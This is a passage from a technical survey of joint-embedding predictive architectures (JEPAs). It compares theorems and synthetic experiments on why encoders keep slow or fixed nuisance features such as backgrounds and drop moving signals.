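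The second result asks how other encoders compare. Let $\mathcal{E}(f)$ be the lowest prediction error that any predictor can achieve with encoder $f$. Let $\nu(f)$ be the variance that remains in the next representation, given the full state of the world and the action. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{E}(f) \ge \nu(f) \ge 0$$

The encoder computes the current representation from the state, so the representation cannot predict the future better than the state does. The error is zero exactly when the current representation and the action determine the next representation. An encoder that records only the background meets this condition, but one that records a distractor or a randomly disturbed foreground does not.

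The objective therefore favours the collapsed encoder over one that records a partly random foreground. If the action fully determines how the foreground moves, an encoder that records the foreground can also reach zero error, so the loss does not favour either encoder.

Sobal and colleagues' experiments show why this exception matters. In a version with three dots, the probe's error was 0.066 for a stationary dot, 0.277 for a dot that the agent moved and 0.273 for a dot that moved at random. Zhang and colleagues interpret these errors as following $\nu$, but $\nu$ explains only the errors for the stationary and random dots. In the basic version of the dataset, the action is the dot's displacement, and if the same holds here, the dot that the agent moved has $\nu = 0$, like the stationary one. Yet its error was as high as the random dot's, and both were above the chance level of 0.235. Something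 other than the minimum of the loss must explain why the model didn't keep the dot that the agent moved.

Zhang and colleagues attribute such choices to a bias in training, which their theorem does not cover. They trained 15 models on the robot videos with SIGReg as the only safeguard. In every model, replacing the true actions with those from another recording eventually changed the predictions by less than 5%, as one would expect of a predictor that copies its input.

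Those runs also tested a possible way to prevent collapse, which is to have SIGReg pool $T$ frames from each recording into one batch. A collapsed encoder then contributes $T$ identical copies of every vector, which makes the expected value of the test statistic $T$ times what it would be for independent Gaussian vectors. All 15 models used pooled batches and still collapsed, although a heavier SIGReg weight delayed the collapse. One reason may be that the representations of an encoder that has not collapsed are not perfectly Gaussian either, so a collapsed encoder does not necessarily score worse.

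### Choosing features as a set

A background feature has a low loss because it predicts itself. A feature can also be worth keeping because it predicts other features, so Levy and colleagues compare whole sets of features.

They assume that the regulariser forces every encoder to produce representations with the same distribution $P$, stored at finite precision. This fixes the entropy of the representation, $H(P)$, which is the average amount of information needed to specify its value. Let $Y_t(S)$ be the joint values of a set of features $S$ at time $t$. The set is feasible if some encoder can represent all of its features and $Y_t(S)$ has exactly the entropy $H(P)$. They also assume that prediction errors are Gaussian, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $k$ coordinates and for every current representation. An ideally trained encoder then represents the feasible set with the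 greatest predictive information:

$$S^\star \in \underset{S \text{ feasible}}{\arg\max}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

They call this set the predictive closure. To prove the theorem, they first note that the best predictor outputs the mean of the Gaussian, which leaves a loss of $k\sigma^2$. The mutual information between successive representations is

$$I(z_t; z_{t+1}) = H(P) - \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e \sigma^2) - c$$

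where $c$ corrects for rounding. Only $\sigma^2$ differs between encoders, so the encoder with the lowest loss also has the most mutual information. The representation and the complete set of features that it encodes determine each other, so this is also the predictive information of the set. If the errors are not Gaussian, the right-hand side becomes a lower bound on the mutual information, and training maximises the bound.

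Maximising predictive information is the same as minimising the sum of two quantities:

$$\underbrace{H\big(Y_{t+1}(S) \mid X_t\big)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I\big(X_t;\, Y_{t+1}(S) \mid Y_t(S)\big)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains unknown about the set's next values given the whole current observation $X_t$. It plays the same role as $\nu$ in Zhang and colleagues' bound. Predictive leakage is the information $X_t$ provides about those next values beyond that in the set's own current values.

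Keeping an unpredictable feature adds aleatoric uncertainty, but it can reduce leakage by a larger amount. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light, and the example here uses invented numbers. Suppose the light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist rides or waits according to the light's colour one step earlier. A weathervane points left or right and keeps its direction with probability 0.9. Each feature has an entropy of one bit, and the code holds two bits.

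| Set | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | Predictive leakage (bits) | Predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cyclist and weathervane | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Light and weathervane | 1.47 | 0 | 0.53 |

Neither the light's current colour nor the cyclist's current movement helps predict its own next value, so a ranking of individual features would put the weathervane first. The light and the cyclist still make the best pair, because the light's current colour determines what the cyclist does next. Two-valued features can't have Gaussian errors, so the example illustrates the criterion but does not satisfy every assumption of the theorem. Levy and colleagues also found this effect in trained JEPAs.

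A fixed background has more predictive information than any of the three pairs. Two bits of background have no uncertainty and no leakage, so their predictive information is the full two bits. The theorem is therefore consistent with the account of slow-feature collapse, although strictly it requires $\sigma^2$ to be positive, which excludes perfect prediction.

If features evolve independently and have equal entropy, the theorem reduces to ranking them individually. If their entropies differ, choosing among them becomes a knapsack problem, in which each feature has a fixed value and takes up a fixed amount of space. When features depend on one another, even a highly predictable group can be excluded if it is too large for the code, because any part that fits leaves out features needed to predict the ones kept.

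### Nuisance that does not carry over

Predictive closure penalizes encoding a noisy nuisance, but a useful signal can also change at random. For example, gusts of wind might push a pendulum while sensor noise disturbs each picture of it, and both make the next frame partly unpredictable. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) prove in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* that an encoder can still recover the pendulum's randomly changing state.

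Their observation is $x = g(s, n)$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ the nuisance. The context $c$ contains what determines the signal's probabilities, such as the previous state and the action. The central assumption is that the nuisance is private to the current observation:

$$n \perp c \mid s$$

Once $s$ is given, the context provides no further information about $n$. The nuisance may depend on the current signal, but it can depend on the past only through that signal.

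The training objective combines two goals:

$$\mathcal{F} = -D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(z, z_c)\,\|\,p_\theta(z, z_c)\big] + I(z; z_c)$$

Here $z$ is the observation, $z_c$ is the context, $q$ is their true joint distribution, and $p_\theta$ is the learned model's distribution over them. The first term measures the mismatch between the two distributions, and the second rewards mutual information. Methods such as InfoNCE and VICReg approximately maximise objectives of this form and differ in how they estimate entropy.

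In the Gaussian version of the theorem, the signal has a Gaussian distribution with fixed covariance around a mean that may depend on the context in any way. The learned model has the same form. The contexts must vary enough to move the mean in every direction, and training must reach an ideal optimum at which the distributions match exactly and the representations capture all the information that the signal shares with its context, $I(z; z_c) = I(s; c)$. That information must also be finite. The signal is then a linear readout of the representation, up to a constant:

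$$s = Az + b$$

The proof starts from the fact that $z$ has kept everything $s$ reveals about the context. Moving from a reference context $c_0$ to any other context $c$ therefore changes the log-likelihoods of $s$ and $z$ by the same amount:

$$\log p(s \mid c) - \log p(s \mid c_0) = \log p(z \mid c) - \log p(z \mid c_0)$$

For Gaussians that share a covariance, the left side is linear in $s$ and the right side is linear in $z$, apart from constants. Each additional context provides one such equation. With as many independent equations as the signal has dimensions, one can solve for $s$. The solution holds in every context because all the Gaussians have the same support. A more general version of the theorem replaces the Gaussians with other exponential-family distributions.

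None of this forces the encoder to discard the nuisance. Mikulasch and Zenke prove that, if the code has more dimensions than the signal, the signal occupies one linear subspace and the remaining directions can hold only nuisance. They partly observed this in an experiment with pairs of rendered images, where lighting and background colour were the signal and the object's properties were the nuisance. With one entropy estimator, a linear probe explained at least 94% of the variance of each signal variable and 64% of the variance of one coordinate of the object's position.

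The guarantee weakens for signals that are hard to predict. If the signal has variance 1 in each direction, the code has the same number of dimensions as the signal, and training falls short of the ideal objective by $\Delta$ nats, then the total squared error of the best linear readout is at most

$$\frac{e^{2\Delta} - 1}{\rho^2}$$

where $\rho^2$ is the share of the signal's variance that the context predicts. With a shortfall of 0.05 nats and a one-dimensional signal, the bound is 0.13 if $\rho^2 = 0.81$. If $\rho^2 = 0.09$, it is 1.17, which is worse than always guessing the average, so the bound guarantees nothing.

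Dust on a lens violates the privacy assumption. Earlier frames show the dust, so they predict its pattern in the current frame even when the pendulum's angle is given. In this theorem, anything that persists counts as signal, whether or not it is needed for a later task. If the dust changes slowly and at random, $s$ must include both the dust and the angle, and an encoder with enough dimensions recovers both. An encoder with too few dimensions cannot reach the ideal optimum, and the theorem does not guarantee that it recovers either one.

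Fixed dust falls outside even this wider definition of signal. A continuous quantity that the context determines exactly has infinite mutual information with the context, and the theorem requires this to be finite. The theorem also requires randomness in every direction of the signal, because the linear readout depends on the Gaussian spread around each prediction. It therefore does not contradict the zero-loss argument, which relies on noise that never changes.

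### Slow and invariant features

Two further results come from the same mathematical tool, the Koopman operator. It takes a function $\psi$ of the current observation and returns the expected value of that function $\tau$ steps later:

$$(K\psi)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(x_{t+\tau}) \mid x_t = x\right]$$

For some functions, called eigenfunctions, this expected value is the current value times a constant, called the eigenvalue. A function that never changes has an eigenvalue of 1, and one whose current value does not help predict its average future value has an eigenvalue of 0.

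Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues, in *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, set out to explain why JEPAs trained on time series group their inputs by type of behaviour. They assume that the data come from $r$ regimes, that a trajectory never leaves its regime and that the code has at least $r$ dimensions. The indicator of a regime, which is 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere, then has an eigenvalue of 1. With a linear predictor $M$, the prediction loss splits into two parts:

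$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M f(x_t) - (Kf)(x_t) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (Kf)(x_t) - f(x_{t+\tau}) \rVert^2$$

The first part is the predictor's error in estimating the expected future, and the second is the randomness of the future around that expectation. Both are zero if the encoder outputs the regime indicators and the predictor leaves them unchanged. All inputs from one regime then have the same representation, which produces the clusters. Any invertible mixture of the indicators does equally well. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues found, on 18 types of synthetic waveform, that the encoder separated the indicators because the predictor was kept close to the identity.

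A constant encoder also has zero loss, because the analysed loss has no regulariser. The theorem therefore explains why clusters are optimal but not how training avoids complete collapse.

If each recording counts as a regime, these clusters are an example of slow-feature collapse. For someone who wants to classify waveforms, the regime is the signal and the position within the wave is a nuisance, but the reverse is true for the physicist with the pendulum films.

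*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* applies the operator to a world without regimes or nuisance. Its $N$ hidden variables are independent Gaussians that all persist equally. If $v$ is the vector of hidden variables, its next value is

$$v' = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

An unknown nonlinear process turns $v$ into the observation. The encoder must produce $N$ numbers with an exactly isotropic Gaussian distribution and make successive representations as close as possible. Let $h(v)$ be the resulting representation. The theorem states that

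$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(v') - h(v) \rVert^2 \ge 2(1-\rho)N$$

with equality only if $h$ is a rotation or reflection of the hidden variables. The proof uses the Hermite polynomials from the linear example, which are eigenfunctions of this process. A polynomial of degree $k$ has eigenvalue $\rho^k$. If one output puts a share $w_k$ of its variance into degree $k$, its correlation between successive steps is

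$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \le \rho$$

and any nonlinear part lowers it. The best outputs are therefore linear, and the Gaussian constraint makes them a rotation or reflection. Within a class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise, the paper also proves that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every optimal encoder is linear.

An approximate version allows for imperfect training. If the loss exceeds its ideal value by $\delta$ and the covariance of the representation differs from the identity matrix by $\varepsilon$, the recovery error is at most

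$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this gives 0.06 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.76 for $\rho = 0.99$. A nonlinear distortion barely raises the loss for very slow variables, so they need much more exact training.

This theorem guarantees that the encoder recovers every hidden variable only because the code has enough dimensions to hold them all. When Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero gave the encoder fewer outputs than there were hidden variables, it kept a subspace that fit and dropped the rest. Which subspace it keeps is an open question. If all variables persist equally, every subspace gives the same loss, so the objective doesn't determine the choice. If some persist longer, keeping those gives a lower loss, and keeping a fixed background, which has an eigenvalue of 1, lowers it most.

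They also trained encoders on images of a simulated two-jointed arm following a learned policy. With frames one step apart, the correlation between a joint's angle in one frame and the next was 1.000 for one joint and 0.999 for the other. A linear probe explained 71% of the variance in the more persistent joint's angle and none of the variance in the other's. With frames eight steps apart, it explained 80% and 78%. But at longer gaps, the probe recovered the less persistent joint better. These data also violated the Gaussian assumption, so persistence alone does not explain the results.

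### Slow factors that are hard to predict

Slow features are often, but not always, easy to predict. For example, an object on a table may lie still for most of a recording and then move when a robot arm bumps into it. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an object can disappear from a representation.

They analyse a linear encoder $W$ and a linear predictor, with and without stop-gradient on the target. The loss is quadratic in the predictor's weights, so they solve for the best predictor by least squares and substitute it back. In the version without actions, the loss without stop-gradient becomes

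$$L(W) = \operatorname{tr}\big(W\hat\Sigma_{11}W^\top\big) - \operatorname{tr}\big(C_z^\top \Sigma_z^{-1} C_z\big)$$

where $\hat\Sigma_{11}$ is the covariance of the next observations, $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of the current representations and $C_z$ is the covariance between current and next representations. The first term is the variance of the next representation, and the second is the part of it that the current representation explains. The encoder can lower the difference by shrinking any direction that it cannot predict. With stop-gradient, the first term does not depend on the weights being updated, so shrinking an unpredictable target earns nothing.

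Shrinking removes noise, but it also shrinks relevant factors that are hard to predict. A regulariser that sets a minimum variance in every direction keeps these factors from vanishing, and a probe can still recover a factor that is small. The representation loses information once it has too few dimensions for all the factors.

In a linear model, one factor follows $s_{t+1} = \varphi s_t + \kappa a_t + \epsilon_t$, where $a_t$ is the action and $\epsilon_t$ is random. Its variance divides into a share $\varphi^2$ from its own past, a share $\alpha$ from the action and an unpredictable share $\delta$, which sum to 1. If a unit-variance coordinate encodes only this factor, its prediction loss is $\delta$. In an invented example, these shares are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 for the object, and 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 for the arm. The object is more persistent, but the arm's loss is one ninth of the object's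 because the predictor receives the action.

Ren and colleagues then ask how easily a new factor can enter a coordinate that already encodes another. For persistent factors, the new one enters more easily if it persists longer than the existing one. Without stop-gradient, it also enters more easily if the action explains more of its variance. Mixing two factors with different dynamics in one coordinate carries a separate penalty, which can keep the first factor in place. In a linear simulation of an arm and an object, the representation lost the object in about half the runs without stop-gradient but kept it with stop-gradient.

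Stop-gradient has a different drawback, which gives the paper its title. Ren and colleagues use "geometry" to mean that distances between representations change smoothly and track progress towards a goal, and "content" to mean that a probe can still recover the relevant factors. Stop-gradient tended to preserve content but made smooth movements look jagged in the representation, while training without it did the reverse.

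With little data, stop-gradient can even lead an encoder to keep noise that is independent from frame to frame, because such noise still shows chance correlations in a finite recording. For $T$ frames with $d$ measurements and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, these correlations are of order $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/T}$, or roughly 0.03 for 32 measurements, 250 frames and a noise standard deviation of 0.3. If they exceed the signal's correlations, the encoder can select the noise. Ren and colleagues prove that an encoder of pure noise can have the same covariance, up to overall scale, as one that tracks the signal. At the noise level above, a linear probe on unlimited data would explain 92% of the signal's variance with the encoder that tracks the signal and none with the noise encoder.

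### When the regulariser rewards noise

*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) constructs cases in which every best encoder keeps unpredictable noise, even with unlimited data. Two views show the same scene, but each has its own independently drawn variation, such as lighting. The prediction term favours an encoder that ignores this variation, but a Gaussian penalty similar to SIGReg's prevents such an encoder from being the best overall.

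The smallest example has two scenes, each with two possible appearances, and a code of one number. An encoder that records only the scene can output at most two values, which is far from a Gaussian distribution, and its total loss always exceeds 0.417. Another encoder outputs 0.1 or 1.3 for one scene and −0.1 or −1.3 for the other, depending on the appearance. Its prediction error is 0.3025, but its outputs are so much closer to Gaussian that its total loss is about 0.369. Every global optimum must therefore give different representations to the two appearances of at least one scene.

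The larger example has 513 scenes and a code of 512 numbers, and every encoder's outputs must have exactly the required variances and covariances. The code has room to represent every scene, but two scenes make up half the data, so any encoder that records only the scene maps half the data to just two points. The table compares such an encoder with one that records only the nuisance.

| Encoder | Prediction loss | Weighted Gaussian penalty | Total |
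|---|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 0 | 2.176 | 2.176 |
| Nuisance only | 1.250 | 0.021 | 1.271 |

Xu's theorem guarantees only that the nuisance supplies more than 0.015% of the variance at every optimum, so some optima might lose very little of the scene. Xu does not show that the nuisance-only encoder is the best one. The size of the effect also depends on the weight of the Gaussian penalty.

These examples do not contradict Mikulasch and Zenke's theorem, even though the nuisance in them is private, as the theorem requires. The theorem allows an encoder to keep nuisance in spare directions, and it assumes that the signal varies continuously around its predicted value. Xu's scenes are discrete and identical in both views, so a code that contains only the scene cannot match the Gaussian model.

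Predictive closure suggests the same explanation. A feasible set must have exactly the entropy that the regulariser requires, and a few discrete scenes may not supply enough. Something else must then make up the difference, and independent noise can do so. A code can therefore require too much entropy as well as have too little capacity.

### Assumptions compared

The table sets out the conditions under which each result holds. Code size refers to the dimension or entropy of the representation.

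| Result | Persistence of the nuisance | Code size | Relations between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-loss encoder, *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* | Fixed within a sequence | No larger than the number of independent noise values | Noise values independent of one another |
| Slow-feature collapse, Zhang and colleagues | Background fixed within a recording and varying continuously between recordings | Any | Unrestricted within the background or foreground; distractors do not depend on actions |
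| Predictive closure, Levy and colleagues | Any | Fixed entropy, too small for all features | Any; independent features compete individually |
| Signal recovery, Mikulasch and Zenke | Private to one observation | At least the dimension of the signal | Signals may influence one another; nuisance may depend on the current signal |
| Recovery in a Gaussian world, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* | No nuisance | Equal to the number of hidden variables | Independent and equally persistent |
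| Koopman invariants, Ruiz-Morales and colleagues | Variation within a regime may have any persistence; the regime never changes | At least the number of regimes | Unrestricted within a regime; no movement between regimes |
| Competition between factors, Ren and colleagues | No separate nuisance; each factor has its own persistence | One coordinate for two factors | Each factor depends linearly on its own past and the action |
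| Gaussian counterexamples, Xu | Drawn afresh for every view | 1 or 512 dimensions, with room for every scene | Nuisance independent of the scene |

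## Synthetic experiments with large or constant nuisances

In natural recordings, it is hard to tell whether a nuisance displaces the signal because it is large or because it stays constant. With synthetic data, researchers can change one property while keeping the other fixed, and they know the true signal that a probe should recover.

### A growing nuisance in a linear system

The "noisy TV" test in *VJEPA* comes closest to a small modulation, because it spreads the signal and the nuisance over the same measurements. A simulated sensor reports 20 numbers at every step, which mix a four-dimensional signal $s_t$ with a four-dimensional nuisance $d_t$:

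$$x_t = C s_t + D(\sigma d_t) + e_t$$

The matrices $C$ and $D$ are random but fixed, $e_t$ is faint sensor noise, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the nuisance. The two variables evolve independently:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + w_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = 0.9\, d_t + v_t$$

Here $A$ is a rotation, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise drawn anew at each step, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. The nuisance is fairly predictable, since its current value accounts for 81% of the variance of its next value.

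Yongchao Huang, the paper's author, trained five linear models on a single recording of 6,000 steps. Each model's representation held four numbers, enough for the signal or the nuisance but not both. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructed the current reading, and an autoregressive model predicted the next reading. The other three models predicted the next reading's representation. JEPA used the VICReg loss, VJEPA predicted a probability distribution instead of a single vector, and BJEPA combined a predicted distribution with a learned prior. The table gives $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that a linear probe explained, on 2,000 new steps.

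| Variable probed | Scale $\sigma$ | VAE | Autoregressive | JEPA | VJEPA | BJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| Signal | 4 | 0.730 | 0.756 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.899 |
| Signal | 8 | 0.499 | 0.578 | 0.930 | 0.870 | 0.841 |
| Nuisance | 8 | 0.620 | 0.449 | 0.183 | 0.251 | 0.238 |

At scale 8, the two models that predict raw readings had lost about half of the signal, while the three latent-prediction models kept at least 84% of it. The differences among those three mean little, because the listed settings include only one random seed. JEPA's scores at scales 0 and 8 are identical on both the training and test data, which may be a copying error.

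Huang explains the result with a proposition on nuisance invariance. Suppose that an observation consists of a signal $s_t$ and a nuisance $n_t$, and that the nuisance adds nothing to what the signal reveals about the future representation:

$$I(n_t; z_{t+\Delta} \mid s_t) = 0$$

The best prediction of $z_{t+\Delta}$ from $s_t$ and $n_t$ together is then the same as the best prediction from $s_t$ alone, so an encoder that drops the nuisance has the same loss as one that keeps both. A reconstruction model has to reproduce the nuisance, so it has a higher loss if it drops it.

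The proposition shows that an encoder may drop the nuisance, but not that training will make it do so. Its assumption also depends on the encoder, because the encoder produces $z_{t+\Delta}$. If the encoder keeps a nuisance with persistence 0.9, the current nuisance helps predict the future representation, and the assumption fails. The proposition therefore can't explain why training dropped the nuisance in this experiment.

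### Why the signal won

A better explanation is that the signal was far more predictable than the nuisance. The rotation $A$ preserves the signal's length, and each step adds a little randomness that never decays, so the signal's variance builds up over the recording. The signal-to-noise ratios in the paper imply an average variance of about 18 in each dimension. The randomness added at each step has a variance of 0.01, so a predictor that has learned the rotation misses about 0.05% of the signal's variance. For the nuisance, the unpredictable share is 19%. Under the linear rule, latent prediction keeps the variables with the lowest $1 - \rho^2$, so it should strongly favor the signal.

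The accumulated variance also means that the signal is not small. The paper describes the nuisance at scale 8 as having up to 64 times the signal's variance, but the ratio it reports there, −2.2 decibels, corresponds to only about 1.7 times. At scale 4, the signal is stronger than the nuisance. The experiment shows latent prediction ignoring a nuisance that is similar in size to the signal but much harder to predict, which is a weaker result than recovering a small modulation.

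This set-up also could not have revealed the failure that a constant nuisance causes, because Huang trained on one recording. A nuisance that is constant within each recording is useful to the encoder only when it differs between recordings.

*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* repeats the test with a signal that shrinks slightly at each rotation, which keeps its variance stable. JEPA again kept recovering the signal as the nuisance grew, but this time the VAE's recovery fell almost to zero. Also training the VAE to predict the next reading raised its score to only 10–20%. An encoder with random, untrained weights did better than either VAE, so training with reconstruction had made the representation worse than no training.

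The paper's proposed remedy is a gated autoencoder, which reconstructs the reading from all of its features and learns which four to pass to the predictor. It outperformed JEPA on these data but had minor trouble when $\sigma$ was 0. The paper's explanation is that absent noise is easy to predict, so the gate can select features that contain no information.

### A moving dot under fixed and changing noise

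Constant features cause a much larger failure in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, the 2022 study behind the zero-loss argument. Each of its videos shows one blurred dot moving around a square for 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels. The encoder converts the first frame into a 512-dimensional representation, and the predictor updates it using each of the 16 actions in turn, which are the dot's displacements. A linear probe reads the dot's position from the updated representations, so it can succeed only if the encoder kept the starting position and the predictor used the actions.

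Sobal and colleagues added a background of either random pixels or small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset, and either kept it fixed within each video or changed it at every frame. A coefficient $\alpha$ set the brightness of the background's brightest pixel relative to the dot's. The dot changes the image much less than Huang's signal does. A rough calculation from the dot's blur suggests that random pixels at $\alpha = 1.5$ have about 25 times the dot's total variance.

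All the methods worked on clean videos and under changing noise. Under fixed noise, JEPAs failed with both kinds of background, whether they used VICReg or a contrastive loss. Reconstruction performed well in every setting up to $\alpha = 1.5$. Lack of data or tuning is unlikely to explain the JEPAs' failures, because each model trained on a million videos and the researchers tried 100 random combinations of training settings for every type and level of noise.

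Tuning affected when each method failed. When Sobal and colleagues chose the settings on clean videos and reused them everywhere, the JEPAs still worked under changing noise but otherwise failed at lower noise levels than before. Reconstruction now failed under changing random pixels, so its earlier success depended partly on finding suitable settings for each kind of noise. Finding them requires labels or some other way to check the representation.

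The failure fits the zero-loss argument because the random-pixel background has 784 independent values, more than enough to fill a 512-dimensional code. When the noise changes, these pixels are useless for prediction.

Reconstruction tolerates such strong noise even though it favors large variables, partly because independent random pixels add the same variance to every direction in the space of images. The directions in which the dot also varies still have the most total variance, so PCA would still rank them first. This reasoning does not cover the photographs, whose variance is concentrated in a few directions, and PCA is linear, while the reconstruction network was not. It does show that we can infer little about reconstruction from a nuisance's total size unless we also know how many directions it occupies.

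### Three dots of equal size

The three-dot experiment from the same study removes the difference in size. The dots appear in separate colour channels without background noise, so none can hide another. The table gives the probe's root-mean-square error in units of the square's side length.

| Method | Stationary dot | Dot moved by the agent | Dot moved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.066 | 0.277 | 0.273 |
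| Contrastive JEPA | 0.025 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Reconstruction | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.182 |
| Supervised training | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.278 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

The VICReg model captured only the stationary dot, most likely because its position persisted. That dot was no larger than the other two, and the six coordinates of all three would easily fit into 512 numbers. An encoder can use spare dimensions for further functions of a feature it already has, as the Hermite polynomials in the linear example showed.

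Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs captured only the stationary dot, but the table supports this less well for the contrastive JEPA. No model can know where the random dot will go, so even supervised training leaves an error of 0.180. The contrastive model's error of 0.193 is close to that limit, which suggests that its encoder kept the dot's starting position. Its error for the agent's dot was also 0.193, about what we would expect if the encoder kept the starting position but the predictor ignored the actions. If so, the predictor was mainly at fault, and a probe applied directly to the encoder's output would have shown a milder failure.

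### Varying how long the noise lasts

Fixed and changing noise are two extremes. Gulati and Nemenman filled in the range between them by letting every pixel of the noise drift at a rate they could set. Within each recording, the noise $\eta_t$ at a pixel follows

$$\eta_t = \mu + a(\eta_{t-1} - \mu) + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,(\xi_t - \mu)$$

where $\xi_t$ is a fresh random value with mean $\mu$, and $a$ is the persistence. With $a = 0$ the noise changes completely at every frame, and with $a = 1$ it is fixed. The square root keeps the variance of the noise the same for every value of $a$, so its persistence can change without its strength. The correlation time, $\tau = -1/\ln a$, measures how many frames the noise takes to fade. The researchers multiplied the noise by a strength $\sigma$ and added it to each frame.

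The experiments tested two quite different contrastive methods. One was the contrastive JEPA from the 2022 study, again on the moving dot. The other, DySIB, compresses two successive frames of a real pendulum film into a few numbers and uses them to predict the numbers for the next two frames. It was trained on 1,000 films of 60 frames each. Both methods took their negatives from the same moment in other recordings.

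For comparison, Gulati and Nemenman trained the same encoders directly on the true position or angle. This baseline helps distinguish a failure of the training objective from the difficulty of detecting the object. The baseline error for the dot was the same under fixed and changing noise, because the encoder receives one frame at a time and a single frame doesn't show whether its noise will change. The pendulum encoder receives two frames. Its baseline error was higher under fixed noise, which hides the same part of the pendulum in both frames, whereas changing noise may hide a part in one frame and reveal it in the other.

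Under changing noise, both self-supervised methods stayed close to their baselines as the noise grew stronger. Under fixed noise, their errors rose towards the level of random guessing, well above even the pendulum's higher baseline. This failure is more convincing because the researchers selected results in the methods' favour. For each dot condition, they tried 50 combinations of training settings and reported the lowest probe error. For the pendulum, they ran 15 random seeds and took the best result from any point in each training run.

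Between the two extremes, the dot's error rose steadily with the correlation time $\tau$. The transition came when the noise lasted about as long as the recording, at $\tau/T \approx 1$ for recordings of $T$ frames, and curves for recordings of different lengths nearly coincided when plotted against this ratio. This is probably because the predictor starts from the first frame and has to predict every later one, so noise can help with all of them only if it persists from the first frame to the last.

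This ratio is another reason Huang's nuisance was harmless. A persistence of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation time of about 9.5 steps, a tiny fraction of a 6,000-step recording. In a 17-frame video of the dot, the same correlation time would span more than half the recording, which would put the ratio near the transition. The comparison is approximate because Huang's JEPA predicted one step ahead and used no negatives.

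### Why longer recordings do not help

Gulati and Nemenman used the moving dot to test whether longer recordings of the same system help the encoder learn its motion, with noise about 100 times the dot's total variance by the same rough calculation as before. Under fixed noise, the contrastive JEPA stayed near random guessing at every recording length. A longer recording contains more positions of the dot, but it also repeats the same noise pattern more often, and that pattern is still enough to distinguish the positive from every negative.

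Longer recordings can help when the noise eventually fades, as with a cloud that drifts past over several minutes. The transition depends on $\tau/T$, so a recording much longer than the correlation time falls outside the range where the method fails. This doesn't work for constant noise, such as a scratch on the lens.

Gulati and Nemenman trace the problem to drawing negatives across recordings, and they show that drawing them within a recording removes the advantage of fixed noise. But the JEPA with VICReg, which uses no negatives, failed on the same dot in 2022. Its variance term may have played a similar role. Sobal and colleagues computed that term separately at each time step, across the videos in a batch, so it required representations to differ between videos. A fixed background meets this requirement just as well as the dot's position does and is easier to predict.

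### Recordings as clusters

The pendulum experiment also shows what the failed representation looks like. Gulati and Nemenman trained DySIB with a two-number code so they could plot it directly. The points formed a ring on clean films, with position around the ring following the pendulum's angle. The ring remained intact under noise that changed over time, but fixed noise of the same strength broke it into clusters, each belonging to one recording.

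The clusters still contained some information about the motion. Within a recording, successive points traced an arc whose direction reflected the pendulum's local movement. But the arcs did not line up across recordings, so the same location in the plot could correspond to different angles depending on the recording. A probe has to use one rule for all recordings, and no single rule could recover the angle accurately.

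Someone with labelled angles for one film might still be able to calibrate a probe for it, but that probe would not work on a new film, because the new noise pattern would place the arc somewhere else. Feature suppression in this experiment therefore involves losing both information and a format shared across films, and a high probe error does not distinguish between the two.

### When a faint pattern is enough

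The noise in the dot videos was strong, but *The obsessed encoder* (Levy and colleagues, Enigma Team, 2026) reports a similar failure with a small pattern. In its experiments, the pattern took over most of the representation when it stayed the same within each sequence, and the encoder ignored it when it changed with every observation.

Levy and colleagues explain both this result and the moving-dot failure by predictive closure. Even the finest details of a fixed pattern perfectly predict their own future values, so they can fill the code and leave no room for the rest of the scene. The pattern must vary enough between sequences to supply the entropy the regulariser requires, but it need not be bright, because the encoder can amplify it.

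Persistence can therefore matter more than size. In Gulati and Nemenman's experiments, noise of the same strength was either almost harmless or ruinous, depending on how long it lasted. The stationary dot was encoded instead of a moving dot that was at least as large. Karmann and colleagues found a similar bias in Pong, where the encoder kept the slowly changing score but not the ball.

The strength of the fixed noise still had some effect, because probe error rose gradually as the noise grew stronger. If only persistence mattered, the weakest fixed pattern would have done as much damage as the strongest. Learning speed may partly explain the difference. In the deep linear models of *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, features with larger covariance usually emerge sooner when the initial weights are very small, so a faint pattern may need more training before it dominates. The choice of training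 settings probably matters too, because Gulati and Nemenman reported the run with the lowest probe error at each noise level, which favours runs that happened to keep the dot. Someone without labels could not select runs this way and might see the failure at weaker noise, as Sobal and colleagues did when they stopped tuning for each condition.

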